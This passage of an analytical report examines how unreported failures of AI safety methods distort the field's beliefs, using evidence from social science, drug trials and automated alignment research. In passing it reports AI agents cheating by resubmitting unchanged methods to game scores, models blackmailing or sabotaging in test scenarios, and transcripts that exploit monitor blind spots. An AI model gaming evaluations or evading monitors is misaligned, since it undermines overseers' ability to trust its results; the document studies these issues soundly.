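No account in the table meets the standard. The DeepMind and WIRED reports are the best evidence of withholding, but they concern other subjects. Bashkansky's account is probably closest to what usually happens to a failed method, and it doesn't involve withholding. The testimony also covers only three companies, so it is a poor guide to how Meta or xAI treat their results.

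The lack of a documented case of suppression is weak evidence that it is rare, because a suppressed negative result would be hard to discover. Outsiders would not know which experiment to ask about. The researchers involved might have signed confidentiality agreements, and few people would risk their career to reveal that a new probe had done no better than an old one. A journalist who heard about the result might not think it worth reporting.

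The lack of a documented case is stronger evidence against regular suppression if such a case would have been likely to come out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a documented case would have emerged by now if labs regularly suppressed failed methods, and a 1% chance if they didn't. Someone who initially thought regular suppression was 50% likely should lower their estimate only to about 48% when no case appears. If the first probability were 60% instead of 10%, they should lower it to about 29%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the main disagreement is about how likely suppression is to leak.

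AI companies leak a great deal, as the sources who spoke to Mills demonstrate. If executives had repeatedly hidden the failure of a major safeguard over their researchers' objections, someone would probably have told a reporter. This reasoning barely applies to minor failures. A manager who tells a team that its null result isn't worth another month of work has arguably withheld a finding, but the manager and the team may not remember it that way.

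The lack of documented cases doesn't show whether labs suppress findings that a method failed, because there would be none if labs never did this or if they hid it well. Reports that OpenAI restricted economic research, or that Google DeepMind blocked unflattering comparisons, make it more plausible that companies would interfere with alignment research too. But they also show that employees will talk about such interference when they think it matters.

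## Can the number of unreported failures be measured?

Employees can reveal that a company holds some findings back, but their accounts don't show how many. Calculating that requires the total number of studies carried out, taken from a list that doesn't depend on how the studies turned out. Researchers in other fields have found such lists in the files of funders and regulators.

### Following every experiment

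The clearest measurement comes from the social sciences. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers propose the experiments, and TESS runs those that pass peer review. It keeps a record of every experiment, whatever the result.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used those records to trace 221 experiments. They looked for a paper on each experiment and, if they couldn't find one, asked the researchers what had happened. They classified the results as strong, mixed or null, depending on how far the data supported the researchers' hypotheses. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with about 20% of those with null results.

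The difference was even larger at the writing stage, where researchers wrote up about 96% of their strong results and only 35% of their null results. Once written, papers in both groups had about a six in ten chance of publication. Journals may still have been responsible indirectly, because researchers expected rejection. Of 26 who explained in detail what had happened to their null results, 15 said they had given up because they saw no prospect of publishing them. Nine had turned to other projects. The other two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

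A search only for blocked papers would have missed most of the unreported TESS results. The same may be true at AI companies, where several employees have described results that nobody had the time or a suitable place to publish. The TESS researchers had less excuse than most for ignoring a null result, since their designs had passed review and their samples were good. An alignment team can more easily blame a bug or a poor choice of settings, so it might leave a larger share of its null results unreported.

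### What drug companies left out

Antidepressant trials are a closer parallel, because the companies that ran them also sold the drugs. A company seeking US approval for a drug must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients.

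| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the trials published in journals, 94% appeared positive, but the FDA judged 51% of all the trials to be positive. The drugs also looked about 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

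Counting missing papers would have found only the 22 negative or questionable trials that were never published. To identify the other 11, Turner and colleagues needed to know what each trial was originally meant to measure, because some of the articles emphasised a different, more favourable outcome. A list of an AI lab's projects would have the same limitation. An investigator would also need the team's original plan, or at least its first internal report, to notice that a method had failed at its intended task and succeeded at another.

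Turner and colleagues had no academic trials for comparison. The best review comparing industry-sponsored studies with others is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that had compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17–37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19–51%).

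Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Companies may have hidden more of their failures, but they may also have compared their drugs with weak competitors or run trials only when they were fairly sure of success. Lundh and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because completed reports don't show how many trials were run. A similar comparison of alignment papers from companies and universities would have the same problem, and weak baselines are common in machine learning.

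When the total number of studies is known, companies don't always report a smaller share of their results than academics do. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to post results on a public registry. Only 41% of the trials had results posted on time, but the odds were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The medical evidence is therefore not grounds for assuming that AI companies are more selective than academics.

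### Estimating the gap without a list

Psychologists have used a less direct method. The comparison between 96% positive results in standard psychology papers and 44% in registered reports originally comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021). They took 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 standard papers that explicitly tested a hypothesis, and recorded whether the first hypothesis in each was supported.

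It is hard to believe that 96% of results would be positive without selective reporting. If a share *t* of the hypotheses are true, and a study detects a true effect with probability *p*, the expected share of positive results is *tp* + 0.05(1 − *t*), where 0.05 is the usual false positive rate. Even if 90% of psychologists' hypotheses were true and their studies detected 80% of real effects, only about 73% of their results would be positive. To reach 96%, almost all of their hypotheses would have to be true, and their studies would have to detect almost every real effect.

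Comparing registered reports with ordinary papers doesn't show how many studies are missing. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and 41 of the 71 reports were attempts to replicate earlier work. Among the 30 that tested something new, half the results were positive. Some of the excess positive results in ordinary papers also come from researchers trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked, which leaves no unpublished study. Alignment research has no comparable collection of registered reports, and many of its papers don't test a stated hypothesis.

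### What exists for alignment

The nearest thing to a measurement in alignment is the pilot study by Navaie, who registered a plan to examine at least 30 alignment papers and has so far reported on ten. Four were about training models on human preferences, three about testing models for dangerous behaviour, two about interpretability and one about robustness. Navaie recorded whether each paper showed five signs of careful practice:

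| Practice | Papers that showed it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Testing worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

A paper counted as independently verified only if it cited a replication by another group, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. When none of *n* papers qualifies, Navaie's method gives an upper limit of 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), which for ten papers is 3.84/13.84, or 28%. Navaie concluded that independent verification can't be common. That seems right, although the criterion puts new papers at a disadvantage, because they can't cite replications done after they appear.

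Complete reporting is the marker most closely related to the file-drawer problem. To get full marks for it under Navaie's more detailed scoring guide, used in the audit of eight influential papers, authors have to report failures and null results alongside successes, give enough detail for others to challenge them, and either choose their main measures in advance or explain the choice afterwards.

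The confidence intervals account for the small sample but not for scoring mistakes. Navaie scored all ten papers alone, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed. Navaie also had some stake in finding shortcomings, having proposed a code of research practice to fix them, though registering the criteria beforehand limits how much this could have biased the scoring. The full study will use two coders but will still leave a lot of uncertainty. If three of 30 papers reported completely, the interval would be about 3–26%.

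A larger sample also wouldn't turn this into a measure of unreported failures, because Navaie scores published papers. A team that tested six methods and published only the one that worked could still get full marks for that paper. A team whose only experiment succeeded might score badly for not reporting failures, even though it had none to report. The pilot results aren't broken down by company and university, so they can't show whether industry is worse.

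### Why counting publications doesn't work

A lab that publishes few failures may simply have had few of them. Suppose that a share *f* of the lab's completed tests failed, and that failures make up a share *q* of its published results. Let *r* be the probability that the lab publishes a failure, divided by the probability that it publishes a success. Then

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *r* × *f*/(1 − *f*)

Outsiders can observe *q*. They want to know *r*, but they can't work it out without *f*. If one in ten of a lab's published results is a failure, the same record could mean very different things:

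| Share of all tests that failed | Chance of publishing a failure, relative to a success |
|---|---|
| 10% | Equal |
| 50% | One-ninth |
| 80% | One thirty-sixth |

Nobody outside the labs knows which row is closest to the truth. A team that tries speculative ideas should have a high failure rate, while a team that makes small improvements to established methods may have a low one.

It isn't clear what to count. Anthropic tested a dozen auditing tools in its AuditBench paper, while OpenAI reported on one method in its midtraining post, yet each is a single publication. Counting every unsuccessful variant in an appendix would give a higher total, but would mostly favor labs that write long appendices.

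### Could AI researchers keep the list?

When AI agents carry out the research, software can record every attempt automatically. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 come close to giving the total number of attempts for this kind of work.

In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work.

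Wen and colleagues hoped that agents would improve the scientific record. They wrote that human researchers usually publish only what worked in the end, whereas with agents "every negative result, every dead-end hyperparameter" goes into the log. But their post doesn't give the number of ideas the agents tried. It describes five in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, all far above the human result. It covers the failures mostly in general terms, for example that reinforcement learning approaches tended not to work on such small models. Their list of released materials includes code, datasets, baselines and the research environment, but not the agents' logs.

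Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how the successful ideas performed when the researchers tried them elsewhere. The best idea scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. The researchers also tested one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which was within the margin of error.

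The two accounts differ on which idea that was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues call it one of the top ideas and identify it as a method that had scored 0.78, well below another that scored 0.93. Someone who read only the summary would think the best method had failed at production scale. So even when a lab publishes a failure, readers may need the underlying record to know what failed.

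Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept better records in the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to work on, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent proposed a way to train a small open model, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It repeated this for up to 48 hours. The system froze each paper before the agent saw any results, so the agent couldn't change its rationale afterwards. Another AI checked that the paper matched the code.

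The agents proposed 1,601 methods in these main runs. For each problem, Chen and colleagues reported one winner, which closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. They plotted the scores of the other attempts but gave no total for how many had improved on the untrained model. They gave more complete counts for some of their additional experiments:

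| Experiment | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ten problems, one at a time | 1,601 proposed | Ten winners reported |
| Resisting jailbreaks, with each team scored on a single test | 1,188 proposed, 453 trained and scored | 405 passed checks for side effects |
| Ten problems at once, on the open model GLM-4-32B | 341 submitted, 340 scored | 267 passed the checks, 116 improved on all ten problems |
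| Ten problems at once, on the open model Qwen2.5-72B | 227 scored | 137 passed the checks, 141 improved on all ten problems |
| Ten problems at once, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | More than 50 tested | One winner reported |

These figures show how much a failure rate depends on definitions. In the jailbreak experiment, 89% of the methods that the agents trained passed the checks, but that was only 34% of the methods they proposed. Passing meant only that a method hadn't noticeably damaged the model's general abilities or made it refuse too many harmless requests, not that it worked. When Chen and colleagues tried each team's winner on three tests it hadn't trained for, the average improvement was close to zero. By that standard, the three best methods were failures, and all 405 could be.

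The number of attempts isn't entirely clear either. The charts of scores for the ten main problems show 1,660 methods, 59 more than the 1,601 given in the text, and most of the difference is in the runs on power-seeking. Some attempts may not deserve to count. A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. But the total leaves out the ideas that agents rejected, because before writing each paper an agent ranked several ideas and pursued only the top one.

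Readers can learn a fair amount about the unsuccessful methods as a group. About 56% relied mainly on ordinary finetuning, and methods with more training data generally did no better. Chen and colleagues also reported that giving agents a human researcher's idea to start from didn't help, and that the lowest-ranked deception method they examined made the model more dishonest than it was before training. But they printed only a couple of the agents' papers, including the winning one on deception. They describe their release as code and benchmarks, and Anthropic's summary adds that the system for running the agents is open source. Other researchers can therefore launch new agents, but they can't look up a particular failed attempt to reduce flattery and see why it failed.

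Chen and colleagues did report every result for one small part of the study. They paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose 30 methods, then tested every method. On three of the seven problems that people attempted, no human idea improved the model without harming its abilities. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so these results are weak evidence of how good the researchers are. These failures were also easy for Anthropic to publish, since they made the company's agents look better.

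Automatic records would help most if labs released them in full. The agents have already written the papers, which removes the main reason that the TESS researchers left null results unpublished. But the records cover only problems with a numerical score, and a lab still decides whether to publish each study. If a lab ran ten such studies and published only the two that went well, those two could list every attempt, but readers would not know about the other eight.

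### A study that could answer the question

Investigators could adapt the TESS design to AI companies. They would list projects using records that exist regardless of the result, such as research proposals and requests for computing time. A team that trains a model with a new safety method appears in those records even if it abandons the idea a week later. The list should include every project in which a team compared a safety method with a baseline and obtained at least one result. Projects from the first half of 2025 would be suitable because they have had about 18 months or more to appear in public, and teams can no longer change how they handled them.

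Two people who didn't know which projects had been published would read the internal notes and decide whether each method had worked, failed or produced mixed results, using the comparison the team had planned. A third person would search for the result in papers, appendices, company blogs and forum posts. For each missing result, the investigators would ask whether the team had never written it up, had written it up but not released it, or had tried to release it and been refused. They would record the reason for any refusal and calculate the results with and without findings that could help attackers.

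Measuring the number of unreported failures requires access that outsiders don't normally have. Embedded assessors would be the obvious people to do it, but they would need to see research records as well as models. The lab would only have to let them publish the number of successes and failures in the sample and how many of each had become public, which wouldn't reveal any of its methods. Before they began, the assessors would need a guarantee that they could publish those numbers whatever they were. The findings could still be biased, because the labs with the least to hide would be the most likely to agree.

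To find out whether industry underreports failures more than universities do, investigators would have to apply the same rules to university projects. Organisations that fund alignment research already have lists of the projects they paid for, as TESS did.

The best measure would be *r*, the chance that a failure is published divided by the chance that a success is. A difference in percentage points could mislead. Suppose a university group publishes 60% of its successes and 20% of its failures, roughly the TESS figures, and a company publishes 30% and 10%. The gap is 40 points at the university and 20 at the company, but *r* is one-third at both, so their published records are equally skewed.

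If *r* is clearly below 1, the lab under-reports its failures. With 100 successes and 100 failures, and publication rates like those in TESS, the estimate would be 0.33 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.51, which is well below 1. Showing that companies are more selective than universities would take more data. If a company published 60% of its successes but only 10% of its failures, half the university rate, a comparison using 100 successes and 100 failures from each side would narrowly miss statistical significance, but 200 of each would show the difference clearly. A single lab might not have 200 failed projects in six months, so the investigators would probably have to combine several labs or cover a longer period.

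The reasons results went unreported would matter as much as the ratio. In TESS, researchers had never written up most of the unpublished null results. If a lab's files instead contained many finished reports of failed methods that managers had declined to release, counting them would be the first direct measurement of withholding.

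## What does selective reporting do to the field's beliefs?

Nobody has counted the unpublished failures in alignment research, so outsiders have to judge a safety method by its published results. If enough failures are missing, a careful reader of honest papers can end up believing in a method that doesn't work.

### Ten teams and a useless method

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief given new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. If a method has a 20% chance of working, the odds that it works are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each new result multiplies the odds by the probability of getting that result if the method works, divided by the probability of getting it if the method doesn't work.

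Suppose a new lie detector has a 20% chance of working before anyone tests it. A test comes out positive 80% of the time if the detector works and 20% if it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds that it works by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

Suppose ten teams test a detector that doesn't work. Two get positive results by luck, and eight get negative ones. Both of the lucky teams publish, but only one of the other eight does. The public sees two successes and one failure.

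One reader takes these three papers at face value. A second reader knows that teams publish every positive result and only a tenth of the negative ones, but doesn't know how many teams tried. This reader has to work out what the published papers would look like in each case:

- If the detector worked, then out of every 100 teams, 80 would publish a positive result and 2 would publish a negative one. About 97.6% of the papers would be positive.
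- If it didn't work, 20 would publish a positive result and 8 a negative one. About 71.4% of the papers would be positive.

A published positive result therefore multiplies the odds by only 97.6/71.4, or about 1.4, while a published negative result divides them by 28.6/2.4, or about 12. A third reader sees all ten results and does not need to correct for selective reporting.

| What the reader knows | Odds that the detector works | Probability |
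|---|---|---|
| Three papers, taken at face value | 0.25 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Three papers, and how often teams publish negatives | 0.25 × 1.37 × 1.37 ÷ 11.7 ≈ 0.04 | About 4% |
| All ten results | 0.25 × 4² ÷ 4⁸ ≈ 0.00006 | About 0.006% |

With this much selective reporting, a few successes would appear even if a method were useless, so a published success is only weak evidence that the method works. A published failure is much stronger evidence than it looks, because failures would hardly ever appear if the method worked.

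The second reader could get the right answer, 0.006%, just by learning that ten teams had tried. Since teams publish all their positive results, the reader could infer that the seven that published nothing had negative ones.

Selective reporting also harms honest researchers whose methods work. If only three teams had tested the detector and all three had published, 50% would be the correct estimate, but a suspicious reader who assumed that most failures were missing would wrongly estimate 4%. Nobody can tell from the three papers alone which estimate is right.

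### Picking the best of many attempts

A single team can cause a similar distortion by trying many methods and reporting only the best. Suppose it tests 100 useless methods whose scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far above average the best of *n* such scores should be, measured in standard deviations:

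(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

If a team tests 100 methods that don't work and reports only the best one, that method will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average by chance. On a benchmark where the standard deviation is 2 points, it will look about 5 points better than average. A useless method chosen in advance would do that well only about 0.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated researchers made roughly 160 attempts per problem, and if none of the methods had worked, the best would still have scored about 2.7 standard deviations above average. A team can protect itself by testing the winner again on new data, where a useless method should score no better than average.

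The same applies to statistical significance. After a thousand attempts, a team should expect a result that chance produces once in a thousand tries. The threshold for a convincing result therefore has to rise with the number of attempts, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues about research done with generative AI.

A second team's search may even seem to replicate the first if readers compare only the headline numbers. *The random analyst* (2026) describes a case with 2,981 candidates, none of which has any real effect, and a standard error of 0.1 on each measurement. The best candidate appears to have an effect of about 0.35, and this figure varies by only about 0.03 from one search to the next. Two teams looking for a large positive effect would therefore report nearly the same improvement, although the chance that they had picked the same candidate is only 1 in 2,981.

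*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of selective reporting outside safety research. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, and the site let companies withhold scores they didn't like. To see how much luck could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of another model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but this experiment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Meta.

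Real attempts are usually more alike than these calculations assume. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 similar versions of a model should raise the threshold for statistical significance only as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would, depending on how similar they are. Forty versions of the same lie detector would therefore mislead a team less than forty unrelated detectors would.

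### How a false claim becomes a fact

More research should eventually correct these mistakes, but it can also make them worse. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) mathematically models a field that keeps testing a claim until the field accepts or rejects it. The claim is either true or false, every test has the same error rates, and positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. Readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but, like the first reader of the lie-detector papers, don't correct for the missing results.

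In this model, readers almost always accepted true claims. Whether they also accepted false ones depended on how many negative results they saw. In one case, readers began 50% sure of a claim and treated it as fact only once they were 99.9% sure. Tests gave a false positive 5% of the time and a false negative 40% of the time. Under these conditions, readers were likely to accept a false claim unless negative results were at least 20% as likely as positive results to be published.

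Each published result raises or lowers readers' belief in a claim. If the share of negative results that teams publish falls below a threshold, the average paper about a false claim raises belief in it. In the lie-detector example, that threshold is a quarter. Suppose 36 teams test the useless detector and publish a tenth of their negative results. The public will see about ten papers, seven positive and three negative, and a reader who takes them at face value will be 98% sure that the detector works, compared with only 50% in the case with three papers.

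Demanding more evidence before accepting or rejecting a claim doesn't necessarily help. In Nissen and colleagues' model, stricter standards made readers more likely to accept a false claim when the false positive rate was 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results were published. A few early negative results were no longer enough for readers to reject the claim, so they went on to see more of the biased evidence.

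Publication rates in other fields fall on both sides of these thresholds. In the TESS survey experiments, null results were published about a third as often as strong ones, a rate high enough to correct a false claim in either example. In the antidepressant trials, companies published negative or questionable results as such less than a tenth as often as positive ones. The comparison is rough because the threshold depends on how often tests go wrong, and nobody knows either number for alignment.

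Popular claims may get corrected sooner, because evidence against a widely held belief is surprising and therefore easier to publish. Nissen and colleagues tried a version of the model in which the chance of publishing a negative result rose with belief in the claim, and readers accepted far fewer false claims. Sparse autoencoders seem to fit this pattern, since Google DeepMind published its negative results after the method had become famous.

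The model leaves out a lot, including that real readers know something about publication bias and that researchers often lose interest in a claim before anyone settles it. Nissen and colleagues had in mind modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies, but an alignment method may become popular after two or three papers, when luck still matters as much as any long-run trend.

Late corrections also allow more misleading papers to accumulate. Grimes (2024), in *Is biomedical research self-correcting?*, modelled a field in which each false result inspires more false results until other researchers respond. In one scenario, a fifth of true null findings came out positive and researchers submitted only half of their null results. One false finding led to about 292 misleading papers before the field corrected it, or about 917 if nobody challenged it for the first two years. In the same model,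 a six-month delay would add about a third to the 292. These totals depend heavily on Grimes's assumptions about biomedicine, but they show why an embargo on a negative result can do harm even if the result is eventually published.

### The practical costs

The most obvious effect is repeated work. Gencoglu and colleagues complained that machine learning researchers waste effort reimplementing methods that others have already found inferior, because those findings were never reported. Some repetition is worthwhile, because the first failure may be a mistake. In the lie-detector example, one negative result lowers the chance that the method works from 20% to about 6%, so a second team might reasonably try again. After three negative results, the chance is 0.4%, and further teams would probably do better to work on something else.

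A published negative result can also mislead people if it is wrong. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a model in which researchers search for the one factor that causes an effect. In this model, publishing negative results saves other teams from retesting the wrong factors. But if a team mistakenly reports that the right factor has no effect, others may stop testing it and waste time on the rest.

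Researchers may also choose the wrong research topics. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, outsiders have to guess what the labs are doing, so they may repeat a lab's work or avoid an obvious idea because they assume a lab is already studying it. If a lab tried the idea and quietly gave up, there may be no one working on it.

Even a small misjudgement can redirect a lot of research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 761 were about interpretability and only 28 were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. If exaggerated hopes for one interpretability tool had led to just 4% of the interpretability papers, that would be about 30 papers, more than those four subjects received combined. The count covers formal publications, so it misses much of the research on scheming, which often appears in blog posts.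 But the DeepMind team concluded that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool.

The most serious harm would come from a safety argument that relies on a method another lab has privately seen fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer uses three safeguards and believes from published studies that each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same request only 0.1% of the time. If each safeguard really misses 40%, that figure rises to 6.4%, or 64 times as often. The developer may calculate everything correctly and still release an unsafe model. A responsible developer would test the safeguards on its own model, but its tests may leave out the conditions in which the other lab saw them fail.

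### AI systems that learn from a biased literature

AI systems increasingly read papers, propose ideas and run experiments, so they can inherit the gaps in the literature. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) measures the problem with the "null result gap", which is the share of published claims that appear successful minus the share that are true or hold up when others repeat the work. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful, but only about 36% of a sample of 100 studies replicated, so the gap is about 56 percentage points. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology. Selective publication is only one cause, since small samples and flexible analysis also produce results that don't replicate.

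Chauhan argues that an AI system could make the bias worse in three stages. Its search tool may find mostly positive papers, because authors often leave negative findings out of their abstracts. The language model may then summarize mixed evidence as if it were consistent, and an automated reviewer may favor ideas that sound confident and new. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined multiplier of about 2.18.

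The combined multiplier of 2.18 is illustrative rather than measured. Chauhan chose the three multipliers behind it after looking at studies of related problems, and setting each at 1.1 would give only 1.33. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1, and Chauhan says the result is an index, not a probability. The argument that the three biases push in the same direction is more convincing than any particular number.

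Chauhan describes four ways this could go wrong:

- A system proposes an idea that researchers have already disproved, because it has read only the early, positive papers.
- Several systems draw on the same biased papers and cite one another, so their agreement looks like independent evidence.
- One system's claim comes back as another system's confirmation, although nobody has run a new experiment.
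- A system is highly confident in a claim that nobody has replicated.

Ego depletion is the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A large replication found little support for the theory, but an AI system given only the older papers could write a well-referenced proposal based on it without inventing anything. There is some evidence that current AI tools overlook corrections. In one study that Chauhan cites, a ChatGPT model wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the problems.

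Chauhan doesn't estimate the gap for alignment research. Missing results may also matter less to AI agents doing research than to human researchers when experiments are quick. An agent that can test an idea on a small model in half an hour loses little by repeating someone else's failure. It would depend much more on the literature when planning an expensive experiment on a frontier model.

### When the missing results are reassuring

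Selective reporting can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Suppose researchers test a model in 40 scenarios. It commits no sabotage in 38 of them, and in the other two it commits sabotage in 20% of trials. If the researchers publish only the results from those two, readers will see a sabotage rate of 20%, while the average across all 40 is 1%.

The way researchers design and score a test can affect the field's beliefs much as selective reporting does. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that the scenario in a well-known blackmail study had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal. In a study of models cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included some unexpected moves that might simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues also noticed that researchers often describe such work as preliminary, but others cite it as if it were firmer.

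The missing null findings on hazards matter more for some claims than others. One well-documented case proves that a model can blackmail someone, however many times it has behaved well elsewhere, but doesn't show how often it would do so in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and still concludes that the experiments point to worrying behaviour.

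Companies have a reason to publish reassuring results about models they are about to sell, so the bias towards alarming findings is probably stronger in research papers than in the safety reports they release with new models.

This bias and the unreported failures of safety methods affect different beliefs, so they don't cancel out. A legislator could overestimate both the danger of AI and the effectiveness of the labs' remedies, and might then support strict rules that require companies to use ineffective safeguards.

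### Don't insiders already know?

One objection is that unpublished failures do little harm because the people building AI hear about them informally, as they reportedly do about breakthroughs. An insider who had talked to all ten lie-detector teams would know not to use the detector, regardless of the published results.

But informal knowledge is patchy. A researcher may tell a friend that a method failed without giving the settings or data that would show why. People may also hear about the same failure from several colleagues and count it more than once. In the lie-detector example, someone who mistook one negative result for three would divide the odds by 64 instead of 4, and might abandon a good method. Researchers also have less reason to warn a friend at a competing company, and some may have talked less freely since OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

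Informal contact also does little to help people outside the labs' social circles, such as students choosing a first project, researchers at distant universities and safety teams at small companies. Government officials may have even less access. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that the lack of negative results limits what governance experts can learn about AI's weaknesses.

Selective reporting can mislead policy makers even when scientists reach the right answer. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated this with a model based on the tobacco industry's campaign to create doubt about the dangers of smoking. Scientists in the model compared two options and shared their results with one another. Policy makers heard from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist, who passed on real results, but only those that favoured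 the worse option. In many of the simulations, the scientists settled on the better option while the policy makers became almost certain that the worse one was better.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even if AI labs don't intend it to. Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who were trying to be fair could have much the same effect as a propagandist. They also found that policy makers were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists directly. Officials who want to know whether a safety method works should therefore ask researchers at several labs what they have tried, as well as reading what the labs have published.

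## What would make failed methods more likely to be reported?

A failed method can go unreported because nobody writes it up, because someone in authority blocks the report, or because the researchers leave it out of a paper about something that worked. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, if a company opens a blog for informal notes, its lawyers can still block the same reports as before.

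The TESS survey experiments give a rough idea of how much reporting could improve at the writing and publication stages. Researchers never wrote up most of their null results, and a null result was only about 36% as likely as a strong one to reach the public. That figure would have been about 73% if researchers had written up twice as many null results, or about 61% if journals had instead published every finished paper on one. Alignment researchers can post their work online without waiting for a journal, so the writing stage probably matters even more for them, unless their employers block many reports.

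### Easier places to publish

Informal outlets such as OpenAI's alignment blog and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* make it faster to report a failed method. A team that would need weeks to write a paper about the failure might need only a few days to write a post.

Neither company mentions negative results in its description of the blog. OpenAI wrote that it would rather publish work that looks promising early and get feedback. A failed method seldom looks promising, so a team that followed this advice literally would post its early successes and leave its failures unpublished. If a lab publishes half of its successes and a tenth of its failures, and a new blog raises those shares to 80% and 12%, readers will see more failures than before, but a failure's chance of publication relative to a success's will fall from 20% to 15%. OpenAI's report on midtraining shows that the blog does publish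 failures, though one post can't show how often.

Readers also have to be able to find reports of failed methods. Anthropic lists 19 posts for January to July 2026, and only one has a summary that plainly announces a weakness in a safety method. That summary describes a set of transcripts that exploit blind spots in monitoring systems. Several other posts, including the one on AuditBench, report failures that their summaries leave out. Adding a "negative result" label to such posts would take almost no effort and would let outsiders search for them.

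Machine learning researchers have had places to publish negative results for years. Karl and colleagues mention an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning, which had seen little recent activity, and two workshops that were doing better. A lab that wants more of its failures published probably has to give its researchers time to write them up, as well as somewhere to publish them. It could, for example, ask every team that closes a project for a one-page note on what it tried, what it compared the method with and why it stopped. The note would be easy to write while the team still remembered the details, and the lab could decide later whether to publish it.

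### Registering experiments in advance

Pre-registration creates a public record of a study before anyone knows its results. Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes how this might work in AI safety. Researchers would submit their plans to a database, ideally linked to a journal that guaranteed publication whatever the results. Readers could then see which planned comparisons a team had left out, and could ask why if it never reported anything.

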